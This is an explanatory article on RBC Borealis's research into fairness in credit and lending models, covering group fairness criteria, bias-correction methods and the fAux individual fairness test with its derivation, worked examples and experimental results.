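# Borealis AI's research on fairness and bias in financial models

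## How Borealis AI defines and corrects unfair lending decisions

RBC Borealis is the artificial intelligence (AI) research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, which launched it in 2016 as Borealis AI. The institute develops machine learning models for banking. A small part of its public work concerns fairness, specifically how to tell whether a model that helps decide on loans treats some people worse because of their sex, race or age, and how to correct a model that does. Such models learn from past cases, so if lenders or employers once discriminated, or if the data describe one group poorly, a model can keep producing unequal decisions even though nobody designed it to.

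Borealis AI became RBC Borealis in about October 2024, when it joined the bank's data platform and architecture teams. The post announcing the change is undated, but it mentions a "newly released" ranking of 50 banks by their maturity in AI. RBC's press release about that ranking, *Ranks #3 overall and #1 in Canada for AI maturity* (2024), came out on 17 October. According to RBC, the institute has about 600 employees, including more than 50 PhD-level researchers.

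Borealis AI has few publications on fairness. RBC Borealis hosts a tutorial called *Bias and fairness in AI*. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented a test of whether a model treats individuals unfairly. RBC also applied for a US patent on fairness testing, *System And Method For Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (2022), with Castiglione, Prince and Srinivasa as the inventors. A case study on fraud detection followed in 2025. The remaining publications are for a business audience. They include an essay on bias in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), RBC Borealis's interview with the computer scientist Richard Zemel on what fairness means, and the advice in RBC Borealis's *Advancing responsible AI adoption*.

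The tutorial sets out the definitions that the other work assumes. RBC Borealis' *Top 20 machine learning tutorials and recommended resources* lists Simon Prince, a co-author of fAux, as the tutorial's only author. The tutorial is undated, but the newest works it cites are from 2019, so Prince finished it that year or later. It surveys methods invented by researchers outside Borealis AI.

### Where the bias comes from

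A lender can discriminate without intending to, by applying one rule to everybody that produces widely different outcomes for different groups. Lawyers and computer scientists call this disparate impact. Prince traces it to the amount of data, the content of the data and the form of the model.

A model that generalizes well gives little weight to rare patterns, so it may neglect patterns specific to a small group. Data collection and cleaning can also leave people out. A lender that collects information in only one language misses some people, and an analyst who deletes every record with a missing value removes a larger share of any group whose records have more gaps.

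Data can be misleading even when there is plenty of it. If employers paid women less, the model's training data record women's lower pay but not the employers' conduct that caused it. Prince calls this negative legacy and considers it hard to remove. It is more commonly called historical bias, meaning a link between outcomes and a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, that past prejudice has left in the data. Bias can also arise more subtly. If two branches record data slightly differently and the groups live in different places, the difference in recording becomes a difference between groups.

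The model's form can suit one population better than another. In a linear model, for instance, each extra unit of an input changes the score by the same amount, which could be accurate for one group of borrowers but not another.

These causes call for different remedies. Collecting more records helps a group that the data barely cover, but it does not correct prejudice that the records already reproduce accurately, and may just give the model a more precise estimate of that prejudice.

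### What would count as fair

Researchers distinguish between individual and group fairness. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, whatever their group. Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the approval rate, be equal across groups. Prince deals mainly with group fairness, which is easier to define. Applying individual fairness requires someone to decide what makes two applicants similar. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a study of US mortgage lending, that a measure of similarity drawn from biased data can bring the bias back in.

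Let $p$ be the protected attribute, with $p=0$ for a "blue" group and $p=1$ for a "yellow" one. Let $y=1$ mean that an applicant would repay a loan and $y=0$ that they would default. Let $\hat{y}=1$ mean that the lender approves the loan. Then $Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid p=0)$ is the share of blue applicants who get a loan.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups:

$$Pr(\hat{y} \mid p) = Pr(\hat{y})$$

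Equality of odds requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, and also among those who would default:

$$Pr(\hat{y} \mid y, p) = Pr(\hat{y} \mid y)$$

Equal opportunity keeps only the part about repayers and puts no condition on defaulters:

$$Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, p) = Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1)$$

Two differences measure how far a lender falls short. The statistical parity difference compares approval rates overall, and the equal opportunity difference compares them among repayers:

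$$SPD = Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid p=1) - Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid p=0)$$

$$EOD = Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, p=1) - Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1, p=0)$$

### A loan example

Prince illustrates the definitions with curves of credit scores for two groups of borrowers, a scenario from 2016 work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The invented example below uses whole numbers to make the same points more quickly.

The blue and yellow groups each have 100 applicants. Fifty blue applicants and 80 yellow applicants would repay a loan. A model gives every applicant a credit score. The lender cannot retrain the model and can only choose the threshold above which it approves a loan. The lender first uses the same threshold for everyone and approves 30 blue applicants, 25 of whom would repay, and 70 yellow applicants, 64 of whom would repay.

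The statistical parity difference is $0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40$. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender approves 64 of 80 yellow applicants (0.80) and 25 of 50 blue ones (0.50), so the equal opportunity difference is 0.30, even though the lender never looked at anyone's group. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) treats an equal opportunity difference between -0.1 and 0.1 as fair.

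Suppose the lender now lowers the threshold for blue applicants only, until it approves 52 of them, 40 of whom would repay. The approval rate among blue repayers rises to 0.80, and equal opportunity holds. Overall approval rates still differ, at 0.52 for blue applicants and 0.70 for yellow ones. If the lender goes further and approves 70 blue applicants, 48 of whom would repay, demographic parity holds, but the approval rate among repayers is now 0.96 for blue applicants and 0.80 for yellow ones. The equal opportunity difference changes sign, to -0.16.

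| Rule | Loans | To repayers | To defaulters | Approval rate | Rate among repayers | Rate among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow group, under every rule | 70 | 64 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Blue, shared threshold | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Blue, equal opportunity | 52 | 40 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Blue, demographic parity | 70 | 48 | 22 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
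| Blue, equality of odds (with noise) | 55 | 40 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Equal opportunity gives people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A figure caption in the tutorial incorrectly says it means that the same proportion of each group pay back their loans. In the table, those proportions differ under the equal opportunity rule, with 40 of the 52 blue borrowers (77%) and 64 of the 70 yellow borrowers (91%) repaying.

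### Why no criterion wins

Prince stresses that the tutorial advocates none of these criteria, and there are good reasons to hold back. One is arithmetic. Write $r$ for the share of a group who would repay, $T$ for the approval rate among repayers and $F$ for the rate among defaulters. The group's overall approval rate is $rT + (1-r)F$. Under equality of odds both groups have the same $T$ and $F$, so their approval rates differ by

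$$(r_{yellow} - r_{blue})(T - F)$$

With repayment shares of 0.8 and 0.5, this is zero only when $T = F$, meaning the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. A lender whose model distinguishes repayers from defaulters therefore cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equality of odds when the groups repay at different rates.

The criteria also benefit different people. A lender wants to lend in proportion to the ability to repay, and Prince notes that members of the more reliable group may resent demographic parity because it ignores their record. Demographic parity may also hurt the other group. In the example, it raises the number of blue borrowers who default from 5 to 22, and a default damages a borrower's credit for years. Moldovan likewise objects that strict parity in credit scoring can lead lenders to give loans to people who cannot afford them.

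Whether to correct the gap depends largely on why the blue group repays less often. Prince writes that the score may favour one group, that it may be noisier for one group, or that the groups may really behave differently, and thinks a mixture is most likely in practice. Repayment records look the same whether the gap comes from prejudice, which would be a reason to compensate for it, or from a genuine difference, which would be a reason to let lending decisions reflect it.

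A real lender's data are also less complete than the example's, because the lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Equal opportunity depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can only estimate.

### Equal odds at a price

Moving thresholds may not achieve equality of odds at all. Each threshold gives an approval rate among defaulters and an approval rate among repayers. Plotting these pairs of rates for every threshold produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and equality of odds requires both groups to sit at the same point. In Prince's example, the blue group's curve lies above the yellow group's everywhere, meaning that the score separates repayers from defaulters more accurately in the blue group, so no pair of thresholds gives both groups the same rates.

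The same is true in the invented example, where the lender has to accept 30% of yellow defaulters but only 24% of blue ones to approve 80% of repayers.

One way to achieve equality of odds is to make the blue predictions worse. Prince adds random noise to the blue credit scores, which pulls the blue curve down towards the diagonal line that coin-tossing would produce. Equality of odds holds where it crosses the yellow curve. A cruder kind of noise shows the loss of accuracy in whole numbers. The lender starts from the rule that approves 52 blue applicants, but uses a lottery to decide the cases of a random 11% of the blue group, approving 80% of them. On average, it now approves 40 blue repayers and 15 blue defaulters. The approval rates are 0.80 for repayers and 0.30 for defaulters, the same as for the yellow group.

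Nobody gains much from this, since the same number of blue repayers get loans as before and three more borrowers default. The draw can also give two identical blue applicants different answers, which violates individual fairness. Prince concludes more generally that most remedies trade accuracy for fairness, and that bias is very hard to remove from a trained model.

### Corrections before training

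The alternative is to intervene earlier. For this part of the tutorial, Prince assumes that the two groups truly behave alike, so he treats any difference in the predictions as an error to remove. That assumption matters a great deal, as the numbers below show.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data is the obvious correction, and it rarely suffices. A lender that removes race but keeps addresses has kept a proxy feature, an input from which the model can partly infer race. Prince measures this leakage by the mutual information between the inputs $x$ and the protected attribute, which Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues named latent prejudice:

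$$LP = \sum_{x,p} Pr(x,p) \log \frac{Pr(x,p)}{Pr(x)\,Pr(p)}$$

The fraction compares how often an input and a group occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the inputs reveal nothing about the group. Suppose that 80% of blue applicants and 20% of yellow applicants live east of a river. A model given only the side of the river can guess an applicant's group correctly four times in five, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would reveal the group with certainty. Adding inputs can raise this figure but never lower it. Several weak proxies together may identify the group almost perfectly, and a lender that deletes them all will lose much of its information about repayment. The measure is still useful in practice, because other researchers have proved that how well the protected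 attribute can be predicted limits how much a classifier can discriminate.

Reweighting keeps all the data and changes how much each case counts in training. In the version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders (2012), each case gets a weight equal to the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency it does have:

$$w(p,y) = \frac{Pr(p)\,Pr(y)}{Pr(p,y)}$$

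In the loan example, 100 of the 200 applicants are blue, 130 would repay, and 50 are blue repayers. Each blue repayer therefore gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.65 / 0.25 = 1.3$. The same formula gives weights of 0.7 for blue defaulters, about 0.81 for yellow repayers and 1.75 for yellow defaulters. Multiplying the head counts by these weights gives each group 65 repayers and 35 defaulters. This reduces the mutual information between group and outcome, which Kamishima and colleagues call indirect prejudice, from 0.07 bits to zero.

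The weights partly correct the data if blue borrowers defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged them more interest. But if blue borrowers would default more often even on equal terms, the weights distort the data and the model learns something false.

Other methods edit the data. Kamiran and Calders also proposed "massaging", which trains a classifier, switches some of the labels near its decision boundary in favour of the disadvantaged group, and trains again. This improves fairness in practice but reduces accuracy. Michael Feldman and colleagues instead adjust each input separately, mapping each group's distribution to a common median distribution, much as an examiner might standardize marks from different schools. This can miss bias in a combination of inputs. Flavio Calmon and colleagues handle combinations by learning a random transformation of inputs and labels together.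 They write the transformation as a table of probabilities, which limits it to small numbers of discrete variables, and its randomness causes the same problem with individual fairness as the noisy credit scores.

Irene Chen and colleagues reject trading accuracy for fairness. Instead, they look for the cause of unfairness in missing records or unmeasured variables, which a lender could collect. This approach is the part of the tutorial most relevant to a group that the data barely cover.

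### Corrections during training

A developer who controls the training can also build fairness into the training objective. In adversarial debiasing, one model predicts repayment while a second, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. Training penalizes the first model whenever the adversary succeeds. If training goes well, the repayment model's scores end up containing no information that the adversary can use to predict the group.

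The kind of fairness depends on what information the adversary receives. In the version by Brian Zhang and colleagues that Prince describes, an adversary that receives only the score pushes the model towards demographic parity, because scores that contain no information about the group must have the same distribution in both groups. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, it can already use the fact that yellow applicants repay more often to predict the group. The model can then remove only the information that the score adds to the outcome, which gives equality of odds. Restricting the adversary to people who repaid gives equal opportunity. Alex Beutel and colleagues instead apply the adversary to an internal representation that both models share, to remove information about the group before the model computes a score. Even if an adversary fails to identify the group, a stronger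 one might succeed.

Kamishima and colleagues do not use a second model. They directly penalize any dependence between the prediction and the protected attribute by adding the mutual information between them to the quantity that training minimizes.

Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues set a hard limit instead. For each of $I$ applicants they take the signed distance $d_i$ from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. Training then has to keep the covariance between this distance and the protected attribute within a tolerance $t$:

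$$-t \;\le\; \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} (p_i - \bar{p})\, d_i \;\le\; t$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the protected attribute. When the two groups are the same size, the middle term equals a quarter of the difference between the yellow group's average distance and the blue group's. The constraint therefore stops the model from placing one group, on average, much further on the approval side of the boundary than the other. Distances change smoothly as the model changes, which makes them far easier to optimize than a count of approvals. However, the covariance can be near zero while approval rates remain far apart, because a few blue applicants far above the boundary can offset many just below it. Zafar and colleagues also proposed the reverse problem, which is to make the model as fair as possible within a limit on lost accuracy.

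The choice of stage depends partly on the lender's access to the model. Samad and colleagues observe that a lender can adjust the outputs of a finished model whose internal workings it cannot access, such as one from an outside vendor, while corrections during training require control of the training. Separate thresholds, however, require the lender to consult each applicant's group when making the decision, which the law may forbid.

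### How the corrections perform on lending data

The tutorial reports no experiments of its own. In a separate study, Moldovan tested 12 correction methods on two sets of retail credit applications, including a new one from the Romanian consumer loan market, and scored each method on five fairness measures, accuracy and the lender's expected profit. Moldovan reports serious difficulties in making such methods work under real conditions, and a gap between laboratory development and industrial use.

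In their 2025 paper, Samad and colleagues report a more favourable result from earlier work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization that employs most of them. They applied distribution matching to models for approving and pricing mortgages. This method corrects a model during training by bringing its outputs for different groups closer together. They report that it reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

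That last part is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A possible explanation, suggested by the paper's theme, is that many models can fit the same lending data about equally well and still differ in how they treat groups, so a developer who has never looked for a fairer model may find one without losing accuracy. Such gains are presumably limited, and the approval figure is modest. If the 13% is a proportion of the original gap, as the wording suggests, most of the gap remained after the correction.

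## How the fAux test detects unfair treatment of an individual

Group fairness measures can show that a lender approves too few of the blue applicants who would repay, but not which refused applicants it treated unfairly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that a business could even satisfy such measures unfairly, equalizing its acceptance rates by picking the wrong members of a disadvantaged group.

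fAux (pronounced "fox"), the test that Castiglione and colleagues presented in 2022, gives each applicant a separate score. It compares the target model, whose fairness is in question, with an auxiliary model, which predicts the protected attribute from the same inputs. The score is high if small changes that make an applicant look more like a member of another group also move the target model's prediction.

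### What the older tests miss

Earlier tests of individual fairness fall into three families, which differ in whom they count as similar.

Fairness through unawareness requires only that the model not use the protected attribute, so similar applicants are those who differ only in that attribute. Like deleting the attribute from the data, this leaves proxy features in place, and it can even prevent the model from correcting for them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input corrects this, because the model can then subtract the part of the colour preference that reflects race.

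Fairness through awareness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, starts from a measure $d$ of how different two people are for the task at hand. The model's outputs for them may differ by no more than that:

$$D(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le d(x_1, x_2)$$

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply the measure of distance, and said that obtaining it was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, object that this "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the difficulty of obtaining a measure as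 a barrier to using individual fairness in practice. They propose learning the measure from experts' answers to questions such as whether person A is more like B or C. A tester without such expert knowledge may use the plain distance between inputs, which treats innocent and suspicious differences alike.

Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner and colleagues, requires that a model's prediction for an applicant be the same as if the applicant had belonged to another group. An applicant's sex may have affected their occupation and income, so a tester who changes the entry for sex must also account for its effects on other inputs. This requires a causal model to infer the applicant's hidden background factors, switch the group, and work out what the other inputs would then have been. Castiglione and colleagues note that such models are rarely available. A tester can instead train a model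 to generate the counterfactual applicants, but these models are difficult to train and may produce applicants who don't resemble any real one.

### Defining fairness as a rate of change

fAux aims for the counterfactual answer without constructing the counterfactual applicant. Castiglione and colleagues assume that an unknown process $f_g$ produces an applicant's inputs $x$ from two sets of hidden factors:

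$$x = f_g(z_\perp, \psi(p))$$

Here $z_\perp$ contains everything uncorrelated with the protected attribute $p$, and $\psi(p)$ contains everything that $p$ influences. A target model $f_{tar}$ is individually fair if it gives exactly the same output to any two people who share $z_\perp$:

$$f_{tar}(f_g(z_\perp, \psi(p))) = f_{tar}(f_g(z_\perp, \psi(p')))$$

Suppose that care with money is independent of sex but occupation is not. Under this definition, a man and a woman who are equally careful must get the same prediction, even if their sex has led them into different occupations. In the patent application, Castiglione and colleagues say the definition connects all three older families, though it is closest to counterfactual fairness.

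Nobody observes $z_\perp$, so a tester cannot check the definition directly. The paper replaces the comparison between two people with a rate of change, which it calls the Local Independence Criterion:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f_{tar}(x)}{\partial p}\right|_\infty \le \delta$$

The left side is the rate at which the prediction changes with the protected attribute. The subscript means that if there are several protected attributes, the largest rate is used. The tolerance $\delta$ allows for noise in the data and the model.

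A recorded attribute such as sex usually takes only a few values, so a rate of change with respect to it needs some interpretation. fAux instead uses the predicted probability of belonging to a group, which can vary smoothly.

### Deriving the score

The target model does not take $p$ as an input, so $p$ can affect the prediction only through $x$. The chain rule separates the two steps:

$$\frac{\partial f_{tar}}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial f_{tar}}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial p}$$

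The first factor is the target model's gradient, $\nabla f_{tar}$, which lists how fast the model's output changes with each input. Standard software computes this for a neural network. The second factor is how the applicant's inputs would change with their group, which depends on the unknown process $f_g$.

A model that predicted the inputs from the group could supply the missing term, but not well. Knowing only an applicant's sex, it could do little better than return the average application from a man or a woman. Castiglione and colleagues therefore work in the opposite direction. They train the auxiliary model, $f_{aux}$, to predict the group from the inputs, and then invert it near the applicant. Close to an applicant with inputs $x_0$, the auxiliary model is approximately linear:

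$$p - f_{aux}(x_0) \approx \nabla f_{aux} \cdot (x - x_0)$$

Many different changes in the inputs would produce the same small change in predicted membership. The paper picks the smallest, which lies along the auxiliary gradient:

$$x = x_0 + (p - f_{aux}(x_0))\,\frac{\nabla f_{aux}}{\|\nabla f_{aux}\|^2}$$

The rate at which $x$ changes with $p$ is therefore about $\nabla f_{aux} / \|\nabla f_{aux}\|^2$. Putting this into the chain rule gives the fAux score for one protected attribute:

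$$\text{score} = \frac{|\nabla f_{tar} \cdot \nabla f_{aux}|}{\|\nabla f_{aux}\|^2}$$

The test flags a prediction as unfair when the score exceeds a threshold, which regulators or the results of manual audits would usually determine. The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the inequality and would flag low scores. RBC Borealis's plain-language account of the method repeats the misprint but states the rule correctly in words.

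Suppose a model has two inputs, and that for one applicant the target gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.6, 0). Only the first input reveals anything about the group. The score is the dot product of the two gradients, $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.18$, divided by the squared length of the auxiliary gradient, 0.36, which gives 0.5. To raise predicted group membership by 0.1, the first input has to rise by about 0.17, which raises the target model's prediction by 0.05. A target model with the gradient (0, 0.5) would score 0 because it responds only to the second input.

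RBC Borealis illustrates the same idea with pictures of handwritten digits in which every 9 is red and every 0 is blue. Colour stands in for the protected attribute. A model can learn to tell the digits apart by colour alone, and changing a red 9 along that model's gradient changes only its colour. The auxiliary model's gradient points the same way, so the score is high. Changing the 9 along a fair model's gradient instead begins to close the loop that would turn it into a 0.

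### Small gradients and two variants

The formula divides by the squared length of the auxiliary gradient, so the score grows as that gradient shrinks. If the auxiliary gradient in the example falls from (0.6, 0) to (0.06, 0), the score rises from 0.5 to 5. Yet the caption of the paper's first figure describes a point with a small auxiliary gradient as fair. That description would fit the dot product alone, which falls from 0.18 to 0.018, but it doesn't fit the score.

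The larger score makes some sense. When an input is less predictive of the group, it must change more to raise predicted membership by 0.1, and the bigger change moves the target model's prediction further. But the first input would now have to rise by about 1.7, and a linear approximation made at one point may become inaccurate well before that.

The auxiliary model's gradient can also be small because the model predicts the applicant's group with near certainty. If the model uses the usual logistic function to compute its probability $q$, the gradient is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. Other things being equal, an applicant whose group is predicted at 99% then gets a score about 25 times higher than one at 50%.

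The normalized variant, fAux+NG, divides each gradient by its own length:

$$\frac{|\nabla f_{tar} \cdot \nabla f_{aux}|}{\|\nabla f_{tar}\|\,\|\nabla f_{aux}\|}$$

The normalized score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, ignoring its sign. In the example it is $0.18 / (0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.6$, and it stays at 0.6 when the auxiliary gradient shrinks. However, it also ignores the size of the target gradient, so a target model with the gradient (0.003, 0.004) also scores 0.6, although its prediction barely changes. The score therefore measures how closely the model's sensitivity aligns with group membership, not how much membership affects the prediction.

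The other variant, fAux+IG, replaces both gradients with integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to explain predictions. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

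They give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the ordinary gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. The integrated gradient is 1, which equals the full change. A credit model might similarly respond to a proxy feature only up to some ceiling. The basic test would miss the feature's influence for every applicant above the ceiling, while the integrated version could detect it. However, the integrated version requires the tester to choose a baseline applicant, and any input that equals its baseline value contributes nothing.

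### What a high or low score proves

By the paper's theorem, any model that violates the Local Independence Criterion also violates the definition of individual fairness. If the prediction changes with $p$ faster than the tolerance, two people with the same $z_\perp$ and slightly different $p$ get different outputs, which is unfair under that definition.

Passing the test does not show that a model is fair. A rate below $\delta$ but above zero still violates a definition that requires identical outputs. A model's output can also be flat around one applicant yet quite different for that person's true counterpart in the other group. Castiglione and colleagues acknowledge that the test examines only a small neighbourhood, and suggest chaining several local steps when the target model hardly changes nearby. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), which describes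 a different way of searching for discrimination, likewise cautions that finding none does not generally guarantee fairness.

A high score is not proof either, because the theorem concerns the true rate of change and the score only estimates it. The inputs that best predict the group are not always the ones that differ most between groups. Suppose two independent, normally distributed inputs differ between the groups by the same average amount, but the second has three times the standard deviation within each group. The best auxiliary model gives the second input only a ninth of the weight, because it predicts the group less reliably. A target model that uses only the second input then scores a ninth as high as one that relies equally heavily on only the first, although switching groups would change both predictions by the same amount on average.

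The score also depends on the units of the inputs. With a target gradient of (0.3, -0.3) and an auxiliary gradient of (0.6, 0.6), the effects of the two inputs cancel and the score is 0. If the lender records the second input in units a tenth of the size, its entry in each gradient shrinks tenfold. The score becomes 0.49 and the cosine 0.98, though both models behave as before. A lender therefore has to put its inputs on comparable scales first, and choosing those scales brings back a little of the similarity measure that fAux is supposed to do without. In the patent application, Castiglione and colleagues accept that fAux learns its own metric, but argue that this metric follows from their criterion and does not need an expert.

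Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, proposed a closely related test. It multiplies the absolute values of the two gradients input by input and adds up the results. This gives 0.36 in the original units of the last example, because opposite effects cannot cancel. They warn that the model predicting the protected attribute may learn correlations that are not causal and so cause false alarms, which also applies to fAux. They also argue that their test will not miss real violations as long as that model captures the correlations correctly. This seems too optimistic for any test with a threshold, since the noisier input in the earlier example would also lower their score.

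A flag also does not show who was disadvantaged. Ben-David and colleagues argue that evidence of individual unfairness should compare particular people and specify which of them the decision mistreats. fAux computes a slope rather than comparing the applicant with a second one, and it takes the slope's absolute value, which discards the direction. A lender could keep the sign to see whether looking more like a member of the other group raises or lowers the prediction.

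### Data and access

The auxiliary model cannot learn to predict the protected attribute without records of it, and regulations sometimes prevent a lender from collecting them. Castiglione and colleagues suggest that a similarity-based test may be better in that case. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), testers also cannot directly apply counterfactual or group measures when demographic information is incomplete.

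However, the lender needs the attribute only to train the auxiliary model. After that, it can score a new applicant from the ordinary inputs alone. A lender could perhaps train the model on customers who volunteer the information, provided that they resemble its other customers.

The tester also needs the target model's gradients. Maughan and colleagues point out that their own test has this requirement, which prevents journalists and other outsiders from using it, and the same is true of fAux. Decision-tree models are a further problem because their outputs change in steps and have no useful gradients.

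### When a difference may be legitimate

The definition counts every effect of group membership as unfair, whatever its cause. Castiglione and colleagues describe a hypothetical credit agency that wants to automate its credit card decisions. It trains a model on account data, transaction histories and demographic information to predict who will default. The model learns that people above a certain income are more likely to pay. Because average incomes differ by gender and age, the model may treat some people unfairly.

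A similarity-based test would struggle with this case. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, and it is hard to define a single distance that covers both tables and time series. Depending on the measure, the test might also flag everything the model is sensitive to without singling out income. fAux can find that income helps predict sex or age and that the target model relies on income, which the paper says reveals the discrimination.

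But income is also evidence that someone can repay. Castiglione and colleagues accept a similar defence elsewhere in the paper. Women in a standard dataset on adult incomes work fewer hours a week on average, and the researchers consider it fair to use hours to predict income, even though fAux will flag hours. The score cannot show whether a woman's income is lower because an employer was prejudiced or because she works shorter hours.

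Kusner and colleagues consider a loan applicant whom a prejudiced employer refuses to hire and who is therefore more likely to default. Under their definition, the lender may not base its decision on that extra risk, even if it is real. They also mention variants that allow group membership to affect the decision through some routes but not others, which would let a lender use hours worked but not the effects of prejudice. fAux cannot make that distinction, so a person has to judge whether the lender has a legitimate business reason to use each flagged input. The test is also unsuitable when the outcomes in the data are biased and a lender uses the protected attribute to correct them, because it would treat the correction as unfair.

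Castiglione and colleagues caution against relying too much on mathematical measures of fairness. They recommend using fAux as one part of a validation process in which investigators also consider the effects of each input and look for other sources of bias, such as contaminated labels.

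## What the fAux experiments found

A test of individual fairness is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how a model would have treated a real applicant if they had belonged to another group. Castiglione and colleagues therefore compared fAux with rival tests on artificial data, for which they could compute the answer. They also tried the tests on three public datasets about real people, where the evidence is less direct.

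### Building data with known answers

Each artificial dataset combines two public ones. The label in one dataset becomes the outcome to predict, and the label in the other serves as the protected attribute. In four of the eight main datasets, the outcome comes from Backache, a small set of medical records, and the protected attribute comes from Magic, a set of telescope readings. The other four combine two credit datasets, Credit and Australian. The labels' original meanings don't matter, but the protected attribute must be easier to predict than the outcome. A tuned classifier scores 0.987 on Magic and only 0.545 on Backache. A model trained on the combined data is therefore likely to use the protected attribute as a shortcut.

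The shortcut works only if the outcome and the protected attribute are correlated. A bias parameter $b$ controls this by mixing two tables of probabilities:

$$P_{bias} = (1-b)\,P_{min} + b\,P_{max}$$

In $P_{min}$ the two labels are independent, and in $P_{max}$ they are as closely associated as their overall frequencies allow. If both labels split the data evenly, a bias of 0.5 means that 75% of one group and 25% of the other have the favourable outcome.

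For each source dataset, the researchers trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates new inputs from a label and some random hidden factors. To create an individual, they draw an outcome and a group, generate both sets of inputs and fuse them into $x$. Switching the group while keeping everything else fixed gives the same individual's counterpart, $x'$. The true unfairness is the difference between the target model's outputs for the two:

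$$IFS = |f_{tar}(x) - f_{tar}(x')|$$

A decision counts as unfair if the difference exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set based on how much the difference varies when there is no bias.

The researchers fused the inputs in two ways. Concatenation puts them side by side, so (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7) become (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7). The outer product multiplies every input from one dataset by every input from the other, giving (0.06, 0.14, 0.24, 0.56). A model can still recover the originals, since the first two products add up to 0.2, but every input now mixes information about the outcome with information about the group. The outer product also produces many more inputs. The paper's settings imply 38 inputs for Backache and Magic after concatenation and 360 after the outer product, compared with 79 and 1,470 for the credit pair.

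### fAux against its rivals

The main rival method is *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019). It trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of competing neural networks, to turn each woman's record, for example, into that of a similar man. It then collects the women for whom the target model's decision would change. FlipTest needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders can use it, and it shows who loses from the difference. In an invented hiring example, the rejected women whose male counterparts would get the job had much less work experience than those men. An investigator can then ask whether the employer is justified in using experience.

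The other competing methods are similarity tests. The simplest uses the unweighted distance between inputs, and another weights that distance with a linear auxiliary model. A third, Unfair Map, changes an applicant's inputs step by step in directions linked to the protected attribute to search for a similar person whom the model treats differently.

Castiglione and colleagues scored every test by average precision. A test that ranks every unfair decision above every fair one scores 1. If two of four decisions are unfair and a test ranks them first and third, it scores about 0.83. A random ranking scores roughly the share of decisions that are unfair, so a score of 0.3 may be no better than chance if unfair decisions are common.

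| Outcome / protected attribute | Fusion | Bias | Unweighted similarity | FlipTest | Basic fAux | Normalized fAux | Integrated fAux | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backache / Magic | Outer product | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.598 | 0.332 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.998 |
| Backache / Magic | Concatenation | 0.5 | 0.306 | 0.880 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Backache / Magic | Outer product | 1 | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.311 | 0.978 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
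| Backache / Magic | Concatenation | 1 | 0.307 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credit / Australian | Outer product | 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.965 |
| Credit / Australian | Concatenation | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.678 | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.966 |
| Credit / Australian | Outer product | 1 | 0.355 | 0.701 | 0.564 | 0.910 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Credit / Australian | Concatenation | 1 | 0.309 | 0.732 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

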